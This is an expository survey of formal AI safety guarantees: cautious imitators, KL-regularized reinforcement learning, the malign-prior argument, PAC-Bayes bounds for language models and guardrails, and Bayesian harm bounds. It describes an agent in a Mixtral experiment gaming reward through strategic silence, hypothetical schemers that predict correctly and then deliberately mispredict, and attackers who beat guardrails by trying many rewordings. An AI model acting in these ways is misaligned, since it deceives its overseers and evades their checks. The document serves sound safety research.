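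The paper's toy example shows how far such a bound can be from actual behaviour. An imitator learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. It considers 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator and uses α = 10^(−14). In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the probability of ever dropping the true one is at most about one in 190 million. But the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for about that many steps.

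Another of their theorems limits how likely an event can become when the imitator takes over from the demonstrator. In the toy example, this limit falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. All these results assume the true model is on the list, an assumption Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they have no general advice on getting one.

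### Staying close to an imitator

Companies that train language models commonly use a simpler safeguard. They reward the model for good answers but penalize it for moving too far from a base model that imitates human text, as measured by relative entropy (KL divergence). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this safeguard can fail even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people who would never cause harm.

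An imitator trained on human behavior gives reasonable probabilities to what people do, but it may also give small probabilities to things they would never do. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, an agent can take that action one time in a thousand without any penalty, because it matches the imitator exactly, even though its KL divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

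The main theorem relies on the fact that, for every model of human behaviour, the imitator's list contains another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then acts to earn nearly the highest possible reward. Data from before the event fit both models equally well, so the second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, where Δ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and one technical quantity. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to near-optimal behaviour while diverging from the imitator by only about Δ bits in total. If Δ is 100, the divergence over a million actions averages 0.0001 bits per action.

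More training data hardly helps, since it only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument is weaker where it relies on a quantity that combines the target reward with the imitator's probability for the whole history, because Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that this quantity can have a short description.

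The paper tested the mechanism on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and received more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. Its total distance from the base model was capped at either 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat cap, the agent used much of its allowance early to establish a pattern of saying nothing. Continuing that pattern added little to the distance and earned a neutral score whenever the student was also silent. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teacher better in 89% of comparisons. This supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show while adding little to its distance from the base model. It doesn't test whether the best-rewarded policies are generally simple.

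As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring the distance from the cautious imitator of 2021 instead. If the true model is among those the imitator considers, any policy within a given distance of the imitator is also within that distance of the demonstrator. This holds at every time with probability at least 1 − α/w. The second harm bound of Bengio and colleagues relies on a similar condition. But if no policy is within the allowed distance, the agent has to stop and ask for help. When the paper appeared, nobody had a practical way to train such an imitator.

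### When a bounded number of errors is no comfort

The theories that switch also explain why a limit on total error may be of little use for safety. The argument has four premises:

1. The theorem limits total error but not when the errors happen.
2. The limit is large enough to allow at least one serious error.
3. At some decisions, a single error does damage that no later learning repairs.
4. Nothing keeps the errors away from those decisions.

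It follows that a predictor can satisfy the theorem and still cause a catastrophe.

Solomonoff's cumulative bound fits the first premise, and the second premise is also hard to avoid. In the hospital example, estimating a 1% risk of poisoning as 0.01% adds only 0.036 to the total error. If w is the learner's weight on the true theory at that point, a limit of ln(1/w) rules out even one such mistake only when w is above 96%. A learner with that much weight on the true theory has little left to learn, and its operator would still need a way to know w.

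Whether a system's mistakes cause irreversible damage depends on the application. A spelling checker can make a thousand mistakes without lasting harm, but a system that controls drug doses can't. Christiano's comment about BoMAI concerned the premise that early mistakes do no irreversible damage, since an argument about the limit is reassuring only if the agent and its users survive long enough for it to apply.

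Most of the disagreement is about the timing of errors. Suppose a predictor makes a billion decisions, ten of them critical, and 1,000 of the billion are serious errors. If the errors fall at random, the probability that any of them hits a critical decision is about one in 100,000. If something chooses when they occur, ten errors are enough to make every critical decision wrong. The cumulative bound is the same in both cases. A bounded error count is therefore useful evidence when there is also good reason to think that errors are unrelated to the stakes, but the theorem doesn't provide that reason.

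### Could a theory choose when to mispredict?

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign" because some of its simple theories contain agents who would choose when an error occurs. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail.

Suppose Solomonoff's predictor receives data from a camera on Earth, and people use its forecasts for important decisions. The intended theory has to describe our universe and then pick out this camera, which may take many bits. A rival program simulates a simpler universe where intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants realize that their universe is one of the theories in the prior. To gain influence elsewhere, they work out what data people like us would feed into such a predictor and reproduce it in an easily described part of their universe. They predict correctly for years and then make one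 false prediction when it serves their goals.

The rival program can be short because it doesn't have to describe this planning. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe with such inhabitants. They would concentrate on important decisions and on predictors whose universal machine favours their own universe, which Xu guesses would save a further 30 to 40 bits. Xu argues that the program needs no extra instruction to predict correctly and later stop predicting correctly, because the switch results from the inhabitants' choices.

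All this is compatible with the cumulative bound. If the rival program is 20 bits shorter than the intended theory and the two dominate the mixture, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million at the moment of the switch. That outcome adds about 20 bits to the cumulative loss and refutes the rival. A bound of a million bits would allow 50,000 such failures, each caused by a different theory.

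Cohen disputed the argument in an exchange with Christiano under Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen mainly objected that the inhabitants can't observe which parts of their universe the program prints. Even a small machine might have 80 output instructions with three options each, which gives about 10^38 possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano answered that the inhabitants can try many channels at once. He added that their guess doesn't need to be good in absolute terms, since a program that reads one particular camera on Earth also relies on an arbitrary channel.

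Cohen then estimated how many bits each step would require. The theory with scheming inhabitants needed 96 bits in total, compared with 30 for a harmless program that directly selects data relevant to important decisions. This would make the harmless program about 10^20 times as likely. However, Cohen's 50% range for just one step, in which the inhabitants guess the output channel, ran from 18 to 150 bits. Christiano replied that for any such harmless program, there should be a simpler one that searches for signals a civilization has left on purpose, and the two did not reach agreement.

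In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic, accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff's predictor assigns little probability to running on a computer inside the universe it predicts, so it may give too much weight to strange explanations of its own situation. But Wyeth lists many conditions that must all hold for the attackers to succeed. Their universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life early, and the inhabitants need vast computing power and a strong interest in other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

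Wyeth also argues that the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering, because the easily described moments for an attack become rare. But this is another guarantee in the limit, and Wyeth concedes that the suspicion of interference could influence decisions for many years.

In the comments under Wyeth's post, one reader proposed considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time, which still bounds total error. Another reader objected that the limit on running time would probably exclude our universe as well, so the predictor would have to rely on programs that predict well by other means. Some of these might have goals of their own, stay far below the error bound and time their false predictions carefully. The first reader replied by citing the bound again, which doesn't address the timing.

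The dispute is unresolved because nobody has proved how much weight the exact universal prior, or any approximation of it, gives to such theories. Wyeth notes that a real system would have to use an approximation, and the argument may or may not apply to it. A bound on total error doesn't show that errors occur at random, but an auditor also has no good reason to expect simulated schemers in a particular trained network.

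### What an auditor would still need to know

The four proposals mix asymptotic and finite results:

| Proposal | Result in the limit | Finite result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | It plans only with harmless theories | None for safety | When this starts, how severe the memory penalty must be, and whether the memory assumption is true |
| Pessimistic agent | It does at least as well as its mentor and rarely defers | It causes a given unprecedented event with probability at most (1 − β)/w_E | w_E |
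| Cautious imitator | It asks for help less and less often | It drops the true model with probability at most α/w | w |
| Staying close to the cautious imitator | None needed for safety | It stays as close to the demonstrator as to the imitator, with probability at least 1 − α/w | w, and a practical training method |

Without a value for w or w_E, the finite safety results can't serve as certificates.

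None of the four papers applies its guarantee to a deployed system. The restaurant example is a simulation, and the Mixtral experiment tested the ordinary safeguard, not the proposed remedy. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained in a way that reflected their idea and called for a major industry effort to produce one.

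## How tight are finite-sample bounds for trained neural networks?

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new data. Developers calculate it from the model's error on the training data and a measure of its complexity. This calculation uses the prior weight of the trained model, a model the developers have, whereas the safety bounds for the pessimistic agent and the cautious imitator depend on the prior weight of an unknown truth. For deep networks, generalization bounds were useless for a long time, often above 100%, but a few are now within a percentage point of the measured error.

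### A bound for every model at once

Suppose a model h classifies responses as safe or dangerous. Let R(h) be its error rate on new cases and R̂(h) its error rate on n training examples, which are i.i.d. draws from the same source. If the developers had chosen h before seeing the examples, a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality would apply:

P[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

But training selects a model because it does well on the training examples. Among a million models that guess at random between two labels, about one will label 20 examples perfectly, and its training error of zero is no evidence of skill. The inequality therefore has to hold for all the candidate models at once.

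The developers give each candidate a prior weight P(h) before they see the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. They also choose δ, the total probability of failure they will accept, and allot each candidate the share P(h) · δ. They then set exp(−2nε²) equal to this share and solve for ε to get that candidate's margin. The probability that at least one candidate exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate stays within its margin, including whichever one training selects.

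File size is a convenient source of weights. If h takes L(h) bits to store, and no model's file is the beginning of another's, the weights 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. The bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, a network that compresses to 125 kilobytes uses a million bits, or 20 bits per example. The square root is then 2.63, so the bound on the error is at least 263%, which is vacuous. If the network compresses to 1,000 bits, the square root is 0.083. With a training error of 5%, the bound on the error on new cases is then 13.3%.

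The margin depends mainly on the number of bits per example. At one bit per example, it is already 59 percentage points, more than the 50% error rate of a coin toss between two classes. Above about 2.9 bits per example, it exceeds 100 points. The confidence level affects the margin much less. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million widens the margin of the 1,000-bit network by less than a tenth of a point.

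PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this argument to a random choice among models. The developers pick a distribution Q over models after seeing the data, and the relative entropy between Q and the prior replaces L(h) · ln 2. If many similar settings of a network's weights work equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which gives a lower relative entropy than singling one out. Despite the name, Q doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule, and the prior doesn't have to give any weight to the truth. A bad prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, so the bound doesn't require realizability.

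### Solomonoff's prior with a real file

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from Solomonoff's prior, 2^(−K(h)), and replace the uncomputable K(h) with the size of a compressed file. The bound still holds because K(h) is at most the length of the file plus a few bits to mark where it ends, and overestimating K(h) only loosens it. Here K measures the complexity of a network that anyone with access can compress, whereas in Solomonoff's own error bound it measured the complexity of the unknown source of the data.

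The choice of universal machine also becomes manageable, because here it is the choice of a file format for the trained network. The developers must fix the format before they see the data. Otherwise they could assign the trained network a one-bit file and get a tight but worthless bound. Nobody could say which universal machine was the right one for AIXI, but an auditor can check that the file format was fixed first.

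### How the bounds stopped being vacuous

Early theory measured the flexibility of a whole class of models rather than the complexity of a single model. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way. For deep networks, it typically far exceeds the number of training examples, which makes the resulting bounds vacuous.

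In 2017, experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks in practical use easily fit random data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) credits these experiments with renewing interest in the problem of generalization. Suppose a network memorizes 50,000 images with random labels from ten classes. It makes no training errors but gets about 90% of new random labels wrong. The same architecture also makes almost no training errors when the labels are correct. A bound based only on the architecture and the training error must therefore allow for an error rate of about 90% in both cases.

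A bound based on file size can distinguish a network trained on correct labels from one that has memorized random labels. A random choice among ten labels carries 3.3 bits of information, so a network that has memorized 50,000 of them needs a file of about 166,000 bits. The margin is then at least 107 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be. With correct labels, a much shorter file may be enough.

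Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained useful error bounds for networks with up to millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They added random noise to the weights and adjusted the noise to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. For a network that distinguished the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the bound on its error was 16.1%, and its measured test error was 3.4%.

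*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) identified a limit of the most common proof method, uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between observed and true error for all models in a set at once. The paper constructs cases in which every classifier that training produces has a true error below some small ε. But for each training set, there is another, equally typical data set that the resulting classifier gets almost entirely wrong. A bound that covers all such pairs has to allow a gap of more than 1 − ε, so it is vacuous even though the classifiers are accurate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) adds that uniform convergence may still work if training includes explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

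Most researchers who get useful bounds change the network, usually by compressing it, and then certify the changed version. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) instead bounds the original network's error by certifying a simpler substitute and measuring on unlabelled data how often the two networks disagree. The original's error can exceed the substitute's by at most the rate of disagreement.

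For an image classifier with a measured error of 5.84%, one paper's best bound was 17.36%. An older kind of bound, which measures complexity by the size of the weights, gave about 4 × 10^21 percent for the same network. The 17.36% bound relied on a substitute model that learned from a random part of the data and was tested on the rest. A substitute certified by its compressed size gave a bound of 35.06%, so compression alone still gives rather loose guarantees for a whole network.

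### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, and the model's log loss has none, so Lotfi and Finzi's group mixed the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing to cap it. They treated each document as one example because the tokens within a document depend on each other.

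Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that could be compressed into a small file. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits per token, and the upper bound was 12.12, below the 15.62 bits for random guessing. An ordinary GPT-2 had a measured loss of only 4.35 bits, but its file was so large that the bound was 70.76. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee covered a model of little practical use.

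Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got more from the data by treating tokens instead of documents as data points. Given the preceding text, the difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss is zero on average. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, covers sums of such differences even when the tokens depend on each other. With 1.2 trillion tokens, this method was enough to certify models that people use, compressed to two bits per weight. The bound for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 was 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

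Larger models generally predict better, but the bound for LLaMA2-70B was worse, at 6.14 bits, because its file is larger. At two bits per weight, the smaller model takes up about 14 billion bits, or 0.012 bits per token of data. The square root in the bound is then about 0.064, compared with 0.20 for the larger model. If the forecasts give uniform guessing a 1% share, losses can vary by about 21.6 bits, so the margin is roughly 1.4 bits for the smaller model and 4.3 bits for the larger one.

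These bounds also cover less than the document-level ones. They limit the average loss on redrawn next tokens while keeping the contexts from the data fixed, so the guarantee doesn't extend to contexts that don't occur in the data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative, because an estimate of it has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But the correlation comes from only four sizes of GPT-2, and a guardrail has to handle prompts that nobody has written before.

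*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient ratio for a given computing budget. The bound adds a margin to the measured loss. When the loss varies little from token to token, the main part of this margin is proportional to the description length per token instead of its square root. In a typical example with three bits per parameter, the measured loss is about 2 nats per token and the margin is about 1.8, so the bound is about 3.8. Random guessing would give a loss of 11.

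Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of models, from 70 million parameters upwards, but left out the largest, with 12 billion, because it didn't compress properly. The bound improved with size, as the measured loss did. They also used the fall in a model's loss during training to estimate how much information it has absorbed. This estimate grows more slowly than the number of parameters, and they expect it to give shorter descriptions than counting bits per weight once models reach about 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate is a promising explanation of why large models generalize, but it includes a quantity without a proven lower limit, so it doesn't yet support a certificate.

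### Certifying a small change to a large model

The tightest recent results take an existing model as given and bound the error after a small adaptation, rather than certifying the whole model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large adaptation and then taught a tiny one to imitate it. Only the tiny adaptation's file counts in the bound, so the large one can be any size. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the unadapted model's.

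Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied the same idea to guardrails, which are models that classify a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing guardrails with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their smallest adaptations store one two-bit number for each layer of the network and a single 16-bit scale. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, this takes 80 bits, plus 11 to mark the end of the file.

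In the simple formula above, 91 bits cost 1.0 percentage point with the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled responses. With the 792 examples of Egida, a collection of attempts to get around safety training, they cost 20 points. Lamb and colleagues used a sharper inequality and found the same pattern for Qwen3Guard, another model with 8 billion parameters:

| Adaptation of Qwen3Guard | Data | Bound on error | Measured error |
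|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | BeaverTails | 100% | 14.1% |
| Tiny | BeaverTails | 16.9% | 16.2% |
| Tiny | Egida | 36.0% | 15.8% |

On BeaverTails, the adaptation with a useful certificate is thus less accurate than the standard one. At the measured rates, it would make about 21,000 more mistakes per million responses.

The certificate also assumes that the original model is independent of the examples used for the bound, because the 80 bits describe only the change to that model. Its 8 billion parameters are treated as part of the file format and add nothing to the count. Lamb and colleagues write that they aren't aware of any overlap between the examples and the original models' training data. But BeaverTails appeared in 2023, two years before Qwen3Guard, so it could have been in that data, and an auditor would need the training records to rule this out.

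*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from ordinary test data. This still seems right for whole networks. Tiny adaptations are an exception when labelled data are scarce, but even then, Lamb and colleagues got tighter bounds from test data once they set aside about 10% of the examples in their two smallest datasets.

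### From average error to rare harm

Every bound in this section limits average loss on data from the same source as the examples. Suppose one response in 10,000 is dangerous, and a guardrail has a certified error rate of at most 16.9%. All its errors might be dangerous responses that it approves, so the bound on the share of dangerous responses it misses is 16.9% divided by one in 10,000. That is 169,000%, which is vacuous because a share can't exceed 100%.

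Guaranteeing that the guardrail misses at most 1% of the dangerous responses would require a certified error of one in a million. With a 91-bit file, the square-root formula requires 33 trillion examples to certify that. A sharper formula applies when the model makes no training errors, because a model with an error rate of at least ε classifies n examples without a mistake with probability at most exp(−nε). It still requires 66 million examples, all correctly labelled and classified.

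Developers can do much better by certifying the miss rate separately, using only dangerous examples. With 10,000 such examples, the margin for the same 91-bit file is 5.7 percentage points, however rare dangerous responses are in use. This works for common kinds of harm, but there may not be 10,000 real examples of the worst kinds. If developers write artificial examples instead, the bound applies to those rather than to real ones.

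A guardrail that blocks actions above a risk threshold needs accurate probabilities. Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). For the tiny adaptation of Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails, the bound was 0.138 and the measured score was 0.131. But if the hospital guardrail underestimates a 1% risk of poisoning as one in 10,000, its expected Brier score rises by only about 0.0001. The bound is far too coarse to rule out such errors, even if the guardrail makes them at every dose.

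Compression might make rare failures more likely. The 2024 study by Lotfi and colleagues trained small language models on both rule-based and random number sequences. As the researchers stored the weights less precisely, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the rule-based ones. If a guardrail has memorized that an unusual combination of drugs is fatal, a developer who compresses the guardrail to get a better certificate could erase that fact while barely changing the average error. Nobody seems to have tested this on a guardrail.

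The bounds also stop applying when conditions change. If 10% of the responses start to come from a new source, the guardrail with the 16.9% certificate could have an error as high as 25%, because it might get every new case wrong. According to Lamb and colleagues, a different chatbot, system prompt or mix of users requires a new calculation with newly labelled data. Zhu and colleagues also need labelled data from the new setting before they can guarantee anything about it. Companies change system prompts often, so a certificate of this kind could become invalid within weeks.

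An adversary changes the data deliberately. The examples may include attacks, as Egida's do, but the bound then covers only future attacks from the same source. Suppose a guardrail approves one in 10,000 rewordings of a dangerous request. An attacker who uses a program to try 10,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The attacker can then reuse that rewording, and the guardrail will approve it every time.

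## What does the Bayesian bound on the probability of harm prove?

Generalization bounds limit a guardrail's average error on data like its training examples, so a guardrail can satisfy them and still fail on rare actions or actions an adversary picks. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead bounds the probability of harm for each proposed action. Its strongest bound holds at all times, but if the true theory has a tiny prior weight, the guardrail must treat so many theories as plausible that it can end up blocking every action.

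### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues start with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose the committee has 100 members and must decide on a medical treatment. One member estimates a 90% chance that the treatment will kill the patient, and the other 99 estimate zero. The average is 0.9%, so a guardrail that averages the estimates and blocks actions above 1% would approve the treatment. If the one member who objected has the correct theory, the treatment has a 90% chance of killing the patient.

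A guardrail that always uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory can't make this mistake, because that estimate is at least as high as the correct one. However, theories don't all fit the data equally well, and a large enough set will always include one that predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for deciding which theories are plausible enough to count. The paper derives two such rules from the posterior, one for i.i.d. data and one for data of any kind.

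### A bound that starts at an unknown time

For i.i.d. data, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, as in the first section. The proof relies on Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem. If the list of theories is countable and the true one has positive prior weight, its posterior weight converges to 1. From some observation N onward, the true theory therefore has more weight than any other.

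Suppose the guardrail picks a rival theory after N. The rival has a lower weight than the true theory, but its weight multiplied by its predicted probability of harm is at least as high. The rival must therefore predict a higher probability of harm than the true theory does, so the guardrail errs on the side of caution.

Before N, the rule can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 1% and predicts harm with probability 50%, while a rival has a weight of 99% and predicts harm with probability 1%. The guardrail picks the rival because its product of weight and harm probability is larger (0.0099 versus 0.005). It therefore estimates a 1% risk for an action whose true probability of harm is 50%.

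Bengio and colleagues give no convergence rate for this result. They note that a rate would follow if the variance of the evidence per observation were below a single limit for all rival hypotheses. An auditor would have to show that this condition holds for the particular list of hypotheses.

### A bound that holds from the first observation

An agent's choices change as it learns, so the data it collects are usually not i.i.d. For this case, the paper follows the quantity W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the probability that the mixture gives to it. By Bayes' rule,

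new W = W · m(z) / p(z)

Since the true probability of z is p(z), the expected new value is W times the sum of m(z) over the possible observations, which is at most W. W is therefore a supermartingale, meaning a quantity that never rises on average.

Suppose, as in the first section's example, that the coin is fair and the rival theory says it lands heads 60% of the time. If both theories start with equal weight, W starts at 2. Heads lowers the true theory's weight and raises W to 2.2. Tails lowers W to 1.8, so the average is still 2.

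A result called Ville's inequality then limits how far W can ever rise. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a stock whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its present level, an investor could buy now, sell at that level and make a profit on average, which is impossible. If w is the true theory's prior weight, it follows that

P(the true theory's weight ever falls below δ · w) ≤ δ

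With 99% probability, the true theory therefore always keeps at least a hundredth of its prior weight.

This floor can't be much higher in general. In one of the paper's examples, one possible first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a rival, and the two theories make identical predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to roughly δ · w (when w is small) and stays there however much data arrives.

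The floor leads to two bounds on harm. The weaker one takes the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm and divides it by δ · w. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 1%, dividing by δ · w means multiplying by 102,400. A theory with a posterior weight of 10% that predicts harm with probability 0.1% then makes the bound at least 1,024%, which is vacuous.

The stronger bound uses a cautious set, chosen by the cautious imitator's rule: a theory's posterior weight must be at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail reports the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. If

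α < δ · w

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the report is never below the true probability of harm. The proof takes two steps. With probability 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ · w and so stays above α. Any theory with a weight of at least α is in the set, because the combined weights never exceed 1.

This non-asymptotic guarantee covers all times and all possible actions at once. If the guardrail computes the set exactly and the true theory has stayed in it, an agent that searches through millions of actions for one whose risk the guardrail underestimates will not find any. The generalization bounds of the previous section do not protect against such a search. However, an auditor has no value for w, and a small w limits how useful the guardrail can be.

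### The price of a small prior weight

With 1,024 equally weighted theories and 99% confidence, α must be below about 0.00001. If the true theory takes a million bits to describe and has a prior weight of 2^(−1,000,000), α must be below about 10^(−301,032) at the same confidence level.

A rival theory drops out of the cautious set only when its weight falls below this fraction of the total weight of the theories ranked at or above it. Suppose the true theory and the rival started with equal weight, and the true theory now has nearly all the weight. The data must then favour the true theory by about a million bits before the rival drops out. If the two theories differ as much as a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, this typically takes about 34 million tosses, compared with about 230 to reach odds of 100 to 1.

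Other rivals never leave the set. For example, one theory agrees with the true one about everything except that aspirin will become fatal tomorrow. If this exception takes 100 extra bits to describe, the rival has about 10^(−30) times the weight of the true theory. No data collected before tomorrow can change that ratio, and 10^(−30) is far larger than α. Once the true theory has a substantial share of the weight, any rival whose exception takes fewer than roughly a million extra bits stays in the set. A similar rival exists for every treatment the hospital might propose, so the guardrail blocks all of them.

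The bound is still correct in this case, but it is trivial, because a guardrail that approves no actions approves no harmful ones. In a hospital, withholding every treatment would also kill patients. A shorter list of theories might contain no such exceptions, but its developers would then have to justify leaving them out.

Developers could try to increase w. Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that theories people have already written down would have short descriptions, because a program could refer to them by their place in an encyclopedia. Picking out one of a billion scientific papers takes 30 bits, which would allow an α of about 10^(−11). But a theory that covers everything in a hospital would have to combine many papers. Referring to 1,000 of them takes 30,000 bits, so α must be below about 10^(−9,033).

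Another option is to collect data first and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. Cohen and colleagues suggest this for their imitator, which has the same condition on α. If the true theory reached a weight of one half, any α below 0.005 would give 99% confidence from then on, and exceptions that take more than about eight bits to describe would be excluded. How long the true theory takes to reach that weight depends on its rivals. If half of them confidently predict the wrong next action, its weight nearly doubles in one step, but if each rival errs at a different step, its weight hardly grows.

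The operator also can't observe the true theory's weight. A world where aspirin becomes fatal tomorrow has so far produced the same data as a world where it doesn't, and in the first world the true theory has a tiny weight.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum discussion of the imitator, examined whether such slow learning is realistic. One commenter imagined N theories and N decisions. At each decision, a different false theory predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. The learner has to ask a human every time, and each answer refutes only one theory, as in Poland and Hutter's example. It therefore needs roughly N questions, or 1/w.

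Cohen agreed that the imitator could do no better in this case, but called it preposterous as a description of the real world. He argued that reading a single paragraph would refute at least half of the theories that start with more weight than the truth. If every observation did this, a million-bit theory would need about a million observations instead of 2^1,000,000. The commenter replied that this would probably hold only for a while, and that the safety argument would then depend on an analysis nobody had written down.

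Both expected that the theories left at the end might include treacherous ones, which predict correctly until a chosen moment, like those in the malign prior argument. Another participant sketched a method for a simplified case, where the number of questions needed depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous theories' total weight to the truth's weight. If the treacherous theories need 100 fewer bits than the truth, this ratio is around 2^100. Cohen expected the truth to be simpler, since a treacherous theory has to compute both the truth and when to deviate from it. The commenter answered that a program can be shorter than another program it writes. They did not settle whether the truth is simpler, which matters at least as much for a guardrail's usefulness as for an imitator's.

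### Ten arms and 1,024 theories

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The agent chooses among ten slot machines, or arms, for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists.

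If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is an estimate of the average reward that the best arm offers, so the agent's desire for reward conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a threshold, and if it blocks all ten, the episode also ends. The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, one of them with several values of α:

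| Guardrail | Estimate of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's | Almost no explosions with a strict threshold, but many with a threshold of 10% |
| Averaging | The posterior average | No explosions with a strict threshold, but frequent ones with looser thresholds |
| Product rule | That of the theory with the highest product of weight and risk | Very conservative |
| Cautious set, α near 0 | The highest in a large set | Blocks almost all actions, with few explosions and little reward |
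| Cautious set, middling α | The highest in a smaller set | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | The highest in a very small set | Blocks few actions, with frequent explosions |

The cheating guardrail allows explosions because its threshold permits some risk on each action. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Even a perfect bound applies to one action at a time, so the operator has to choose a threshold based on how many actions the agent will take. If a hospital limits the risk of poisoning to one in 10,000 per dose and gives a million doses, it could still expect up to 100 poisonings.

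The theorem applies only when α is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and for 99% confidence α has to be below 0.00001. With any such α, all 1,024 theories are in the cautious set at the start of the game, including the one under which every feature pays. The explosion limit is about 4.1. For an arm with three features, the most pessimistic theory predicts an average reward of 3 and a 13% risk of explosion. With a threshold of 10%, the guardrail therefore starts by blocking every arm with three or more features, which is 95% of all arms. Only 47% of all arms actually carry a risk above 10%.

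In 57% of episodes, the guardrail blocks all ten arms and the episode ends before the agent acts. With a threshold of 1%, this happens in 90% of episodes. For a typical arm, which has five features, the most pessimistic theory predicts an 81% risk, compared with a posterior average of 14%.

More data would shrink the set. With α at 0.00001, ruling out a theory that is off by one about an arm's average reward typically takes about 23 pulls of that arm. But that is almost the whole episode, and the guardrail blocks many of the arms that would provide the evidence.

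At intermediate values of α, the agent can play, but the theorem's lower limit on the probability of a correct bound is negative. In practice, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem required. But for the most dangerous actions, those with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less.

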